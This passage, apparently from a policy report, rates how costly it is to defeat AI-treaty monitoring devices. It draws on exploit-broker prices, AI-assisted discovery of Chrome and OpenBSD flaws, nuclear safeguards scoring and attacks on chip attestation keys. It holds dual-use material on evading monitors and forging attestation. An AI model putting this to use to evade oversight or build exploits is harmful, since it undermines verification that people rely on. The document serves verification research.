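A bounty does not reveal how much work people put in before they succeeded or gave up. A verifier can find out by hiring attackers and timing them. *Adversary Work Factor as a Metric for Information Assurance* (Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood, 2000) proposed rating systems by the effort an adversary needs to reach a given goal, using a red team of hired attackers as the adversary. If four people each spend 150 hours and an expert hour costs $250, the attack costs $150,000 in labour. A failed attempt still gives a lower bound, since a team that gives up after 600 hours would have needed more than that to succeed.

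The result depends on the team as well as the system. A more skilled team would need fewer hours, and the same team would be quicker the second time. Comparisons are therefore safer than absolute figures. If equally skilled teams need 200 hours to defeat one version of a device and 800 to defeat the next, the redesign has probably helped, even if a state's own experts would need less time for both.

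Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, rates safes in a similar way. Its staff attack a sample safe with a specified range of tools, and the label gives how long the safe must resist them, 15 minutes for a TL-15 safe and 30 for a TL-30. The clock runs only while the testers are working on the safe, so a burglar who pauses to rest or change tools would take longer. The rating applies only to the specified tools.

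A safe's 30-minute rating is useful to an owner who knows that guards will answer the alarm in ten. A treaty could rate sealed enclosures for monitoring devices the same way, as long as the rated time exceeded the gap between inspections. An enclosure that resists a full team for 40 hours protects well if inspectors examine the seal every day, but very little if they come once a month. The analogy is weaker for software because an attacker may be able to copy an exploit from one chip to the next with little extra effort, while a burglar has to start again on every safe.

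### Verendel's criticism

Vilhelm Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed attempts to quantify security between 1981 and 2008. It found that researchers had rarely tested their methods against data from systems in use. Many of their assumptions came from other fields, such as reliability engineering, without good evidence that they hold for attackers.

The criticism applies to much of the reasoning about costs. Schechter and Smith derive their formula correctly, but the result depends heavily on how often a theft exposes an exploit, which they do not measure. The bounds of $33,000 and $3.3 million above are based on the assumption that flaws are discovered at random and at a constant rate, as an engineer might assume for component failures. The true rate is unlikely to be constant because attackers learn as they work and share what they find.

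Detection probabilities are harder to test than the cost to break. If a maker claims a cost to break of $1 million and a red team succeeds for $50,000, that single trial casts serious doubt on the claim, because under the same constant-rate assumption a team would be that lucky only about one time in twenty. One missed violation is only weak evidence against a claimed detection probability of 80 per cent, since the layer should miss one in five. It takes roughly 30 trials to distinguish a true rate of 80 per cent from one of 60 per cent, and the people trying to evade detection in those trials have to be as good at it as a state would be. Records of real violations cannot replace the trials, because they omit the violations that nobody discovered.

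The cost to evade lacks this advantage because its definition includes a detection probability. To show that a state must spend $100 million to reduce its chance of discovery to 30 per cent, an analyst would have to measure that chance by running repeated trials at $100 million each. Verendel's criticism therefore applies to the cost to evade at least as strongly as to a detection probability.

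## Exploit-broker prices and the falling cost of finding flaws

Few people have run the trials that would answer Verendel, but exploit brokers already price many exploits. The most valuable ones use a zero-day, a flaw that the product's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Some brokers advertise what they will pay for an attack on a particular phone, and an official who is rating a monitoring device might hope to find the cost of breaking it on a similar list.

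### What a buyer pays for

miner-world.ru's *Теневой рынок кибероружия* ("The shadow market for cyberweapons") describes a trade with three parties. A researcher finds a flaw and writes an exploit. The broker buys it and develops it into a finished product, often a full chain, meaning several exploits that together get past every layer of a device's protection. An intelligence or military agency then buys the product. The broker does not tell the maker about the flaw, because a fix would make the product worthless.

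Discovery is therefore only part of what the agency pays for. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) explains that an exploit is valuable because the buyer assumes that only the buyer and the supplier know about it. Buyers usually cannot inspect an exploit before they pay, and it may lose its value while the seller looks for a customer. In CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026) ("The share of attacks exploiting vulnerabilities has begun to rise again"), the Russian security firm Bi.Zone says that criminal sellers' prices similarly depend on how current, reliable and exclusive the exploit is, and that sellers charge each buyer less when they are willing to sell to more buyers.

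Schechter and Smith's formula for a thief's exploit can be adapted to show how these conditions affect the price. Let v be what a working exploit is worth to its owner each month, r the chance that it works, and h the chance each month that it becomes useless, usually because the maker fixes the flaw. The owner can expect 1/h months of use, so the exploit is worth

W = rv/h.

With invented figures of v = $200,000, r = 80 per cent and h = 5 per cent, W is $3.2 million. If h doubles to 10 per cent, W falls to $1.6 million, even though the flaw is just as hard to find. The formula leaves out the finder's cost, which only sets a floor, because someone who spent more than W would lose money by selling.

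For an inspected state that has to keep a violation hidden, a shorter life also means buying more exploits. Over 24 months it would need about 2.2 of them on average if h is 5 per cent, and 3.3 if h is 10 per cent. At a price equal to W, its total spending would fall from about $6.9 million to $5.3 million, or by less than a quarter, while the price of a single exploit halved. (This assumes that the state can replace an exploit before the verifier notices anything.)

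### Offers and payments

Zerodium, founded in 2015, was the first broker to publish its price list, according to miner-world.ru. Its highest price, about $2.5 million, was no longer competitive by the mid-2020s, when newer firms such as Crowdfense in Dubai had larger budgets. Most payments that both buyer and seller acknowledge come from the makers of the flawed products. Хакер's *ИБ-специалист получил 250 000 долларов за уязвимость обхода песочницы в Chrome* (2025) ("Security specialist receives $250,000 for a Chrome sandbox-escape flaw") reports that the largest reward Google had ever paid was $605,000, in 2022, for a series of five Android flaws. The table compares the phone figures.

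| Date | Buyer and target | Sum | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mid-2020s | Zerodium, its most expensive category | About $2.5 million | Advertised offer |
| 2022 | Google, five Android flaws | $605,000 | Known payment |
| 2024 | Crowdfense, its whole buying programme | $30 million | Advertised budget |
| Late 2025 | Apple, remote takeover with no action by the user | $2 million | Advertised reward |
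| 2026 | Brokers, Android phone, no action by the user | Up to $5 million | Advertised offer |
| 2026 | Brokers, iPhone, no action by the user | Up to $7 million | Advertised offer |

The broker figures are second-hand, and miner-world.ru does not name the firms behind the two 2026 offers. It also reports that complex exploit chains have come close to $10 million, which conflicts with a $7 million ceiling. For Operation Zero, a Russian broker, the US Treasury gives only a total of "millions of dollars" in bounties for exploits against common software.

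Even so, the top offer appears to have almost tripled. The article cites richer competitors and faster updates at Apple and Google, which shorten the life of a flaw. By the formula above, a shorter life should lower the price of an exploit, so the competitors' larger budgets are the more likely reason. Alternatively, phones may have become harder to attack. The offers are not enough to determine which explanation is right, whether anyone has sold an exploit at the top price, or what one would have cost to develop.

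Asking prices are even weaker evidence. Kundu (2026), in *Hackers are selling a critical Windows zero-day exploit for $220,000*, reported that a seller on an underground forum was asking $220,000 for a Windows exploit in March 2026. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in February, so up-to-date Windows systems were safe from the exploit.

### Eight stolen exploits

In the best-documented sale to a broker, Peter Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor, stole at least eight exploit components from his employer between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker. The contractor had intended them only for the US government and select allies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty to Selling Stolen* trade secrets, from October 2025, the company lost over $35 million, and Williams sold the components for the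 promise of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and other property. miner-world.ru gives $1.3 million as the sale price. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* gives that figure only for the forfeiture, and quotes the US attorney for the District of Columbia as saying that Williams sold the secrets for up to $4 million. His contracts also provided for periodic payments for follow-on support, so part of the money was for maintenance.

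| Sum | What it measures | Average per component |
|---|---|---|
| $1.3 million | Money the court ordered Williams to forfeit | About $160,000 |
| Up to $4 million | Sale price, according to the US attorney | Up to $500,000 |
| $35 million | Loss to the employer | About $4.4 million |

None of these sums is the cost of finding the flaws. The employer's loss may well include lost sales. Williams did not have to pay for the research, so he could profit at almost any price, and the broker paid no more than about a ninth of the employer's loss for the components.

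A verifier should take the low price seriously, because a stolen exploit lowers the cost to evade as much as an honestly developed one at the same price. The maker of a monitoring device, or a team hired to attack it, may hold working exploits against it. One disloyal employee could then sell them for much less than they cost to develop. (Governments also have ways of getting exploits without paying market prices at all.)

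On the day Williams was sentenced, the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. In its press release *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale of U.S. Government Cyber Tools* (2026), which digicat reposted in full on a security forum, the Treasury names the firm as Williams's buyer and says it resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. Operation Zero has traded since 2021 and says it sells only to customers from non-NATO countries. The Treasury also sanctioned a second broker, Advance Security Solutions, which operates in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan.

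The sanctions generally prohibit Americans from dealing with either firm. A researcher who risks prosecution will probably demand more money or sell elsewhere, so the price of an exploit can rise even if the product it attacks hasn't changed.

### What AI-assisted searches cost in 2026

While the top offers were rising, several security firms reported that AI had made flaws much cheaper to find. The best-confirmed case is a full-chain exploit against Google's Chrome browser. The security firm XBOW built it between 2 and 7 August 2026 with agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain Exploit* (2026) reports that Google confirmed and fixed all three flaws and paid $250,000, its highest Chrome reward. Google's release notes credit XBOW researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt with two of the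 flaws.

Google's record shows that the flaws were real, but the cost, about $40,000 worth of AI over six days, is XBOW's own figure. Dolan-Gavitt says that before language models a team of four would have needed six to nine months. At $250 an hour and 160 hours a month, their labour would have cost between $960,000 and $1.44 million. If he worked twelve hours a day for the six days in August, his time at the same rate adds $18,000, for a total of $58,000.

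That comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because XBOW set itself the challenge in January and its first full Chrome chain took two months. The $58,000 is closer to the cost of one more chain for a team that already knows how to build them. People also chose the targets and decided which pieces to join. Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile* ("An AI helped researchers 'break' Chrome in six days") reports Dolan-Gavitt's warning that the work took a good deal of human expertise, so a model alone could not be expected to repeat it.

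Other teams' figures vary widely. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* (2026) describes a Chrome exploit chain of five flaws that took three months of part-time work with several AI tools and was reliable by early June. *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, from the security firm Hacktron, describes a much smaller job against an outdated browser build with known flaws. That job took $2,283 in AI charges and about 20 hours of a specialist's guidance. At $250 an hour, the guidance would cost $5,000, more than twice the AI charges.

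Xint, which sells automated security tests, reports the steepest fall in cost. Its *The falling cost of a hack* says that a 25-hour, $350 search with the best model then available failed to find a critical Chrome flaw, and that a later model found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. The summary places the failure eight months before the success, which conflicts with the text, where the flaw could not be found in May and cost $43 to find in July and $4 in September. The comparison also covers only one flaw, which the testers already knew was there. An attacker who does not know whether a product has a flaw also pays for the searches that find nothing.

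Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos Preview show how large that difference can be. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report using the model to search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they note that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. If a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a success is c/p. At $20 a run and one success in a thousand, that is $20,000, or 400 times the $50 figure. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was much lower.

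Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost roughly $10,000. Turning publicly known flaws into working exploits cost under $1,000 in one case and under $2,000 in another. Anthropic reported these figures about its own product. They include the charge for using the model but not the salaries of the people who set up the tests and checked the results.

Several thousand scans of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences prevented Mythos Preview from exploiting any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that merely make an attack tedious to weaken considerably, because a model works through tedious steps quickly, but they expect hard barriers to remain important. A monitoring device's $1 million rating will therefore become outdated sooner if it mostly reflects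 the time a specialist would spend on tedious steps than if the device blocks the attack.

### Why underground prices held steady

Criminal sellers do not seem to have cut their prices. Bi.Zone told CNews in August 2026 that prices on underground forums had remained stable. Exploits for known flaws in web applications sold for $500 to $10,000, while zero-days for targets such as business equipment started at $50,000 and could exceed $100,000. Yet researchers had found 5,681 flaws of the most dangerous kind since January, compared with 3,818 in all of 2025.

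Bi.Zone's explanation is that known AI tools cannot yet write a finished exploit, so attackers still have to pay specialists. That was already doubtful for the best models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) reports a benchmark from the bounty company Bugcrowd and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Mythos, with occasional human hints, reached the highest level of exploitation on 21 of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached it on two. But Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, and XBOW's success with a public model needed an expert, so Bi.Zone may be right about what an ordinary criminal could do in the summer of 2026.

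The forums may also have become less representative of the market. Exploits fell from 18 per cent of their advertisements in 2025 to 13 per cent in 2026, which Bi.Zone attributes to sellers moving to private channels after the authorities and others blocked large forums. If the sellers with the newest and cheapest exploits moved first, forum prices would look steadier than prices across the whole market.

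The simplest explanation is that discovery is a small part of the price. If it makes up a quarter of the price and becomes ten times cheaper, the price falls by only 22.5 per cent, even if sellers pass on the whole saving. Buyers still pay for exclusivity, and for the seller's reputation when they cannot inspect the exploit. Google's top Chrome reward shows how far a price can depart from cost. TechRadar's *Google increases Chrome bug bounty rewards up to $250,000* reported the $250,000 maximum in 2024, and XBOW received that amount two years later for six days' work.

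Prices would also stay up if zero-days remained usable for a long time, but d'Antoine expects those in popular software to have short lives. She calls them "half-days" because AI models search the same code so heavily that someone else will probably find the flaw soon. XBOW had to replace a flaw in one version of its chain because Google already knew about it.

Figures that Bi.Zone released in November 2026 suggest that many flaws on sale last longer. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) ("77% of vulnerabilities that cybercriminals put up for sale never received a public description") covers zero-day advertisements from January to October. Bi.Zone could check 70 per cent of them against public reports, and it found no match for 77 per cent of those. Almost half of the unmatched advertisements were more than four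 months old. Some advertisements may have had no match because the exploit never existed.

Steady forum prices are therefore weak evidence that finding flaws has not become cheaper, because they come from a shrinking sample of advertisements and cover many costs besides discovery. They are better evidence that an ordinary criminal could not yet buy a zero-day for the price of an AI search.

### How long a rating lasts

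A cost figure should include its date and the AI help used. XBOW's figure, dated August 2026, would be $40,000 in charges for a public model, plus six days of one specialist's work after months of preparation. Without the specialist's time and the preparation, a verifier might think that anyone with $40,000 could do the same. It should also be clear whether the figure includes failed searches, which account for the gap between $50 and $20,000 in Anthropic's OpenBSD test.

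A state that searches for flaws with a foreign company's AI model may reveal its plans to that company, and d'Antoine warns that using such tools could make the resulting exploit useless. A state can avoid this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in April 2026 that open-weight models would catch up in finding flaws in about six months. An inspected state might also have access to an unreleased model from one of its own companies. A verifier that tests a device only with public models would then overestimate the cost to evade.

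An agreement could require a minimum cost to break and set an expiry date for each rating. If the cost halves every H months, a device that first costs C₀ to break stays above the minimum M for

H × log₂(C₀/M) months.

A device rated at $10 million has a tenfold margin over a $1 million minimum. That margin lasts 13 months if H is 4 and 53 months if H is 16, the rate of decline that the margin for cipher keys could absorb.

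Nobody has measured H for monitoring devices, but Anthropic reported early in 2026 that its models' success rate had doubled in six months on one security benchmark and in four months on another. If the price of an attempt stays the same, doubling p halves the expected cost c/p. The success rate on one benchmark cannot keep doubling, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent. A benchmark task may also be much easier than a sealed device.

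The cost can also drop suddenly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test with Mythos Preview, the model wrote 181 working exploits, though in a setting without some of the browser's defences. An annual review could miss a change of that size for most of a year. The parties would do better to repeat the attack on each device whenever a much stronger model appears, as well as on a fixed schedule.

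### A detection probability for the same device

A rating in percentages would not necessarily have stayed accurate for longer. For example, a device might give the verifier a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation, but only 20 per cent if the inspected state has a working exploit. In the table, which uses invented figures, the exploit costs $1 million at first and $100,000 two years later.

| Rating | When the agreement starts | Two years later |
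|---|---|---|
| Cost of reducing detection to 20%, C(20%) | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Detection against $50,000, D($50,000) | 90% | 90% |
| Detection against $500,000, D($500,000) | 90% | 20% |
| Detection against $5 million, D($5 million) | 20% | 20% |

After two years, the cost rating is wrong by a factor of ten. Whether the detection probability is also out of date depends on the evader's budget. For an evader with $500,000, it has fallen sharply, and a verifier tracking only the probability would have had no warning before the exploit became affordable, whereas tracking the falling cost would have given some. For a state that could always spend $5 million, the correct probability was 20 per cent from the start and has not changed.

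A detection probability can therefore stay the same because the device was already weak against that opponent. It also stays the same where evasion does not depend on an exploit. For example, cheaper searches for software flaws do not by themselves change the chance that an engineer reports a secret training run.

Defenders can use the same tools. Anthropic argues that the abilities that make its models dangerous also make them valuable for finding and fixing flaws, and Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition. If a device's maker spends $20,000 on a search and repairs everything it finds, an attacker who spends the same on a similar search should find less. The cost to break the device could even rise, provided the maker searches first and keeps searching with models as good as the attacker's.

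Repairs have been slower than discovery. When Anthropic published its results in April 2026, over 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, partly because people had to check each report before passing it on. Google now uses separate AI agents to propose fixes for Chrome, choose between them and help write tests. A browser can receive such a fix within days, but a monitoring device in a foreign data centre can receive one only if the inspected state accepts the new software, which it may first want to examine for hidden functions. If the flaw is in the chip itself, the only fix may be to replace the hardware.

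## Nuclear safeguards, where proliferation cost and detection probability are scored together

A rating for an AI monitoring device could include both a cost and a detection probability. Nuclear engineers already have a method for scoring a state's possible routes to a weapon on both, set out in the Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (sixth revision, 2011). Governments use the Forum to develop new types of reactor together, and they want those reactors to be the least attractive route to weapons material.

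The method considers a state that uses its own civil nuclear plants, secretly or openly, to acquire weapons. It corresponds to the inspected state in an AI agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect such attempts through safeguards, its system of inspections, measurements and records. An evaluation assumes that the state makes the attempt, without estimating how likely it is to do so. Analysts estimate the cost of each plan and the probability of detection, but not the other two terms in the earlier decision rule, V (the value of success) and L (the loss from being caught).

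### Six measures

An analyst first defines the threat, including the state's aims, abilities and strategy. She then identifies pathways, the sequences of actions that would take the state from deciding to acquire nuclear material to having a finished weapon. She rates each pathway on six measures.

| Measure | What the analyst estimates |
|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Probability that the attempt fails for technical reasons |
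| Proliferation cost | Yearly cost as a share of the national military budget |
| Proliferation time | Time from the first action to completion |
| Material type | How far the material falls short of what a weapon-maker would prefer |
| Detection probability | Probability that safeguards detect the attempt |
| Detection resource efficiency | Electricity generated for each day of an inspector's work |

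Technical difficulty, cost, time and material type depend mainly on the plant and its technology, while the two detection measures also depend on the inspections the state has accepted.

Proliferation cost is broader than the cost to evade. It covers the money and staff for the whole project, including new facilities, even if the state pursues it openly. It excludes the declared civil plant, which the state has already paid for, but includes changes to that plant, such as those meant to defeat inspection. Similarly, a state inspected under an AI agreement would already have many of the chips it needed, so its cost to evade would not include the price of those chips.

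Detection resource efficiency accounts for the verifier's spending, which also affects the cost to evade. The Forum lists several drawbacks of measuring it as electricity per inspection day. The ratio assumes that each unit of electricity needs the same amount of safeguarding everywhere. It can also give a poor score to a design whose proliferation-resistant features require many inspections. An AI agreement might count how many H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip) one inspector can supervise, but that measure would have the same faults.

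### From segments to a pathway

A full pathway has three stages: acquiring material, processing it and making the weapon. Each stage consists of one or more segments, each a single action inside or outside the declared plants. The analyst estimates every measure except material type for each segment, then combines the results.

Costs simply add up. For detection, if P₁ to Pₙ are the chances that safeguards detect each of n segments, the chance that they detect the pathway is

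P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₙ).

Suppose a pathway has three segments, each costing 4 per cent of the military budget and carrying a 20 per cent chance of detection. The pathway then costs 12 per cent of the budget and has a detection probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Each added segment raises both the cost and the probability of detection.

As with random sampling of AI computation, the formula holds only if the chances of detecting each segment are independent, as the Forum states. If one deception hides all three segments and either works for all or fails for all, the detection probability stays at 20 per cent.

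The number of pathways grows quickly as analysts add detail. Ten ways to acquire material and ten ways to process it already make 100 combinations. Analysts therefore study representative pathways, which may not include the cheapest one or the one least likely to be detected.

The Forum also asks analysts to state a timeframe for detection and to account for the pathway's length. If inspectors discover a five-year project after four years, other governments may have less than a year to respond, because the state may stop hiding the project and speed it up, or switch to a quicker route.

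### The scoring bands

The Forum groups the estimates into five bands. These are the bands for cost and detection.

| Band | Proliferation cost (share of military budget per year) | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Low | 5–25% | 5–25% |
| Medium | 25–75% | 25–75% |
| High | 75–100% | 75–95% |
| Very high | Over 100% | 95–100% |

The Forum offers the bands as examples and lets analysts choose others. Its text also describes a cost scale on which "low" means below 10 per cent, which doesn't match the table. The labels are for comparing pathways, and the Forum warns against using them to pass judgment on a technology.

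The middle band is so wide that improving detection from 30 to 70 per cent would not change the score, although improving it from 20 to 30 per cent would. For the two imaginary AI layers compared earlier, layer A would score high when the inspected state spends nothing or $10 million, medium at $100 million and low at $1 billion. Layer B would score medium throughout. The bands would therefore show that layer A is much more sensitive to spending, but both layers would score medium at $100 million, where the detection probability is 30 per cent for layer A and 60 per cent for layer B.

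### Scaling cost to the military budget

The analyst assigns a project to a cost band by dividing its average yearly cost by the state's yearly military spending. The Forum gives a rough budget of $2 billion a year for a state that has reactors and $20 billion a year for one that also has its own fuel cycle, the industry that makes and processes reactor fuel.

Suppose a project costs $3 billion and takes five years, or $600 million a year. That is 30 per cent of the first state's military budget, a medium cost, but only 3 per cent of the second's, which is very low. A list of dollar prices would not show this difference. The largest sum in the comparison of layers A and B, $1 billion spent on evasion, would only reach the top of the lowest band for the second state, even if it were all spent within one year. Some of the states that an AI agreement would have to bind have far larger military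 budgets than either.

Spreading the cost over time can make a slow project look cheap. If the first state spends the same $3 billion over twelve years, it spends $250 million a year, or 12.5 per cent of its budget, and the cost band falls from medium to low. The time score rises from medium to high, but an analyst who reports only the cost band will miss this change. The longer project also gives inspectors seven more years in which to find it.

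Scaling cost to the military budget helps identify which plans a state can afford, but not whether any of them would be worth the money, because in the decision rule spending matters relative to V. A government that believes its survival is at stake might spend 60 per cent of its military budget on a weapon, while another would refuse to spend 3 per cent on one it does not want.

### Four sample pathways

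The Forum illustrates the scoring with four unnamed pathways. A lower score makes a pathway more attractive to the state on every measure except detection resource efficiency, which mainly concerns the inspectors.

| Measure | Pathway 1 | Pathway 2 | Pathway 3 | Pathway 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Low | Low | Very low | Very low |
| Proliferation cost | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |
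| Proliferation time | Very low | Low | High to very high | Low to medium |
| Material type | Very low | Very low | Medium | Medium to high |
| Detection probability | Very low | Very low to low | Medium to high | High to very high |
| Detection resource efficiency | Low | Low | Low to high | Medium to high |

Pathways 1 and 2 are more attractive than 3 and 4 on both cost and detection probability. The cost scores fall only in the bottom two bands, so no pathway takes more than a quarter of the military budget, and they do not separate pathway 1 from 2 or pathway 3 from 4. The detection scores run from the lowest band to the highest and suggest an order within each pair, although the ranges overlap.

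In this example, the pathways with the lowest detection probabilities are also the cheapest, so D(b), the lowest detection probability that the state can reach by spending b, would be close to its minimum even at a small budget. However, the four pathways are only meant to show how to present results, and real ones might well involve a trade-off between cost and secrecy.

To compare pathways, the Forum removes any that is worse for the state than another pathway on all measures. It calls the remaining pathways the efficient frontier. If ties on some measures are allowed, pathway 2 is removed, because pathway 1 is quicker and at least as attractive on the others. Pathways 3 and 4 remain because they are technically easier than pathway 1. Neither rules out the other, because pathway 4 is quicker and pathway 3 is probably harder to detect.

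If cost and detection were the only measures, the frontier would be the curve D(b), which keeps only the least detectable plan at each budget. Pathway 1 would then be the state's best choice at any budget that covers it. The other measures explain why a state might reasonably choose a pathway that is both more expensive and easier to detect, for instance because the state lacks the skills that pathway 1 needs.

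### Why the scores stay separate

The Forum does not combine the six measures into a single score, because the weights would depend on what the state prefers. Suppose pathway X costs 10 per cent of the military budget and has a 60 per cent chance of detection, while pathway Y costs 60 per cent and has a 20 per cent chance. With equal weights, X averages 35 and Y averages 40, so X looks more attractive to the state. If detection counts twice as much as cost, X averages 43 and Y averages 33, so Y looks more attractive. An analyst who does not know how much the state fears discovery has no basis for choosing between the two rankings.

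The method grew out of an American project whose sponsors wanted the measures weighted. According to the National Academies' *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013), a US government office asked in 2002 for weighting techniques that could vary the priorities. The Forum allows experts to weigh the measures when they compare pathways, and warns that if they do not, readers cannot tell what weights they had in mind. Anyone choosing between two designs will weigh the measures anyway, so it is better to state the weights and show whether different weights would change the choice.

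The decision rule avoids arbitrary weights by expressing everything in money, but it needs values for V and L, which are just as hard to know. A verifier can at least try several values and see which ones change the state's best plan.

### What evaluators found

The Forum says that for some threats and pathways, detection probability may matter most because technical difficulty, cost and time are weak by comparison. It does not say how often this happens. Of the four sample pathways, only pathway 4 clearly fits, scoring high to very high on detection probability and no more than medium on the other three measures.

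A team from several US laboratories used the method to compare four generic types of reactor. According to the Forum, the team thinks a plant's designer directly influences only three of the six measures: detection probability, detection resource efficiency and material type. If so, cost will rarely distinguish one design from another, because much of it is spent on facilities that the state would build elsewhere.

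Cost is a poor way to compare two reactors, but it could be useful for comparing two versions of a monitoring device for AI hardware. The device's designer decides how hard it is to break, and so directly affects what an exploit costs.

The Forum's working group also tested the method on an invented plant. *A Qualitative Assessment of Diversion Scenarios for an Example Sodium Fast Reactor* describes this test as a way to show designers what they can learn from the method. The group concluded that evaluations should begin with descriptions in words, which gave valuable results even for an early design. Evaluators often had to assume unsettled details, such as how long a door would delay an intruder, but once they wrote these assumptions down, they could become requirements for the finished plant. Designers of AI monitoring devices could do the same. If a device's rating assumed that its enclosure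 would resist attack for 40 hours, the maker would have to build an enclosure that does.

The group also called for more standardisation. *Assessing a Proliferation Resistance Methodology* (Arno, Brunett and colleagues, 2025), presented at an IAEA meeting in August 2025, includes a case study for another method, again using a sodium-cooled fast reactor.

### Where the detection figures come from

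The IAEA has records and instruments that no AI verifier yet has, but a detection probability under this method is still a judgement. The Forum describes it as the analyst's degree of belief that safeguards would detect a segment. The estimate is most uncertain for activity outside the declared plants. In 2011 the IAEA had no numerical detection goals for clandestine facilities, and the Forum suggested that where the uncertainty is large, analysts might describe the available detection methods in words. An AI verifier would face the same difficulty with undeclared data centres.

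The Forum recommends a formal procedure in which four to six experts first give separate written estimates with their reasons, then try to resolve their disagreements. It cites studies in which experts consulted less formally ignored uncertainty, underestimated it, or let their colleagues' beliefs influence them. The procedure makes an estimate easier to trace and challenge, but it cannot replace trials in which skilled people try to escape detection.

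Cost estimates also rely on judgement, though analysts can look up military budgets and compare a planned facility with existing ones. The estimates become outdated, too. The Forum expects technical difficulty to decline as a state learns, and a state that needs fewer attempts will probably spend less.

### Cost as a deterrent since 1963

According to the Forum, international and American studies in the late 1970s concluded that no technical arrangement could stop a state determined to get a nuclear weapon. That conclusion does not settle how many states the cost discourages from trying.

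In 1963 the US Defense Department predicted that eight more states would acquire nuclear weapons, for a total of twelve. Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that the department named cost among the things that might deter these states, along with a lack of military need, legal restrictions, international repercussions, moral pressure and the hope that the weapons would not spread. By 2021 nine states had nuclear weapons. South Africa had dismantled its half a dozen, and several other states had given up covert programmes.

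Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than the department expected, but the count does not show how much of the difference was due to cost. Knox and Squassoni write that most observers credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 with the pivotal role. The expected cost did not stop some states from starting covert programmes that they later abandoned. They may have abandoned them because the programmes cost more than they had expected, or for reasons that had little to do with money.

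## The cost of defeating attestation on AI chips

The designer of an AI chip largely decides how much it costs to break the chip's protections, unlike a reactor designer, who has little influence on the cost of a weapons project. In 2025 and 2026, research teams published several figures for the cost of defeating attestation, in which chips produce signed statements about their identity, location or software. These figures are very small, but they leave out most of what an inspected state would have to pay.

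### What a chip's signature proves

*πCreds* (2026) explains that the manufacturer makes attestation possible by embedding a secret signing key in each device. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how attestation usually works. The hardware measures the software as it loads, which produces in effect a fingerprint of it, and signs the result. Someone in another country can then check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the fingerprint with the one they expected.

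Attestation usually comes with confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data and programs while they are in use. Even an administrator with full control of the machine's software can't read or alter them. On an Nvidia system, the AI chip releases the keys for a protected session only after the attestation check succeeds.

A treaty could use both features. Chips could report their locations, so the verifier could track them without entering the building. They could also log their own activity, and a signed fingerprint would show that nobody had replaced the logging software. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two states could test an AI model inside a protected area that runs only code both have approved, without either learning the other's secrets.

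Attestation depends on keeping the signing key secret. A valid signature proves only that the signer had the key or a copy of it, so a state with a copy could report that a chip was in a declared data centre when it was elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue for location reports, and according to *πCreds*, extracting it "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

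### The inspected state holds the chip

Manufacturers designed confidential computing for customers who rent computers in someone else's data centre. These customers do not need to trust the operator's software, but they still rely on the operator to keep intruders away from the machines. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEE.fail*, a summary of one of the 2025 attacks, that many users overlooked this condition and adopted the technology precisely to avoid trusting the operator.

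Under a treaty, the operator is the inspected state or a company that the state can influence. The operator has the chips for years, can practise on spare ones, and can throw away any it damages. Goodin (2025) notes in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that attackers who work on their own servers do not need stealth.

An inspected state may also have power over the manufacturer that issues the certificates on which trust in the chip depends. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so in an agreement between the United States and China, China would have to consider whether the US government could obtain valid keys without opening a chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into chips.

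New proposals often exclude physical attacks. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to the properties of large AI models, assumes an opponent who controls the machine's software and may try to forge attestations, but it treats physical attacks on the hardware as out of scope. That may be reasonable for a company dealing with a customer, but a treaty has to cover physical attacks as well.

### Published equipment costs

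Intel's confidential computing features are called SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's is Confidential Computing. The table lists four physical attacks on these products.

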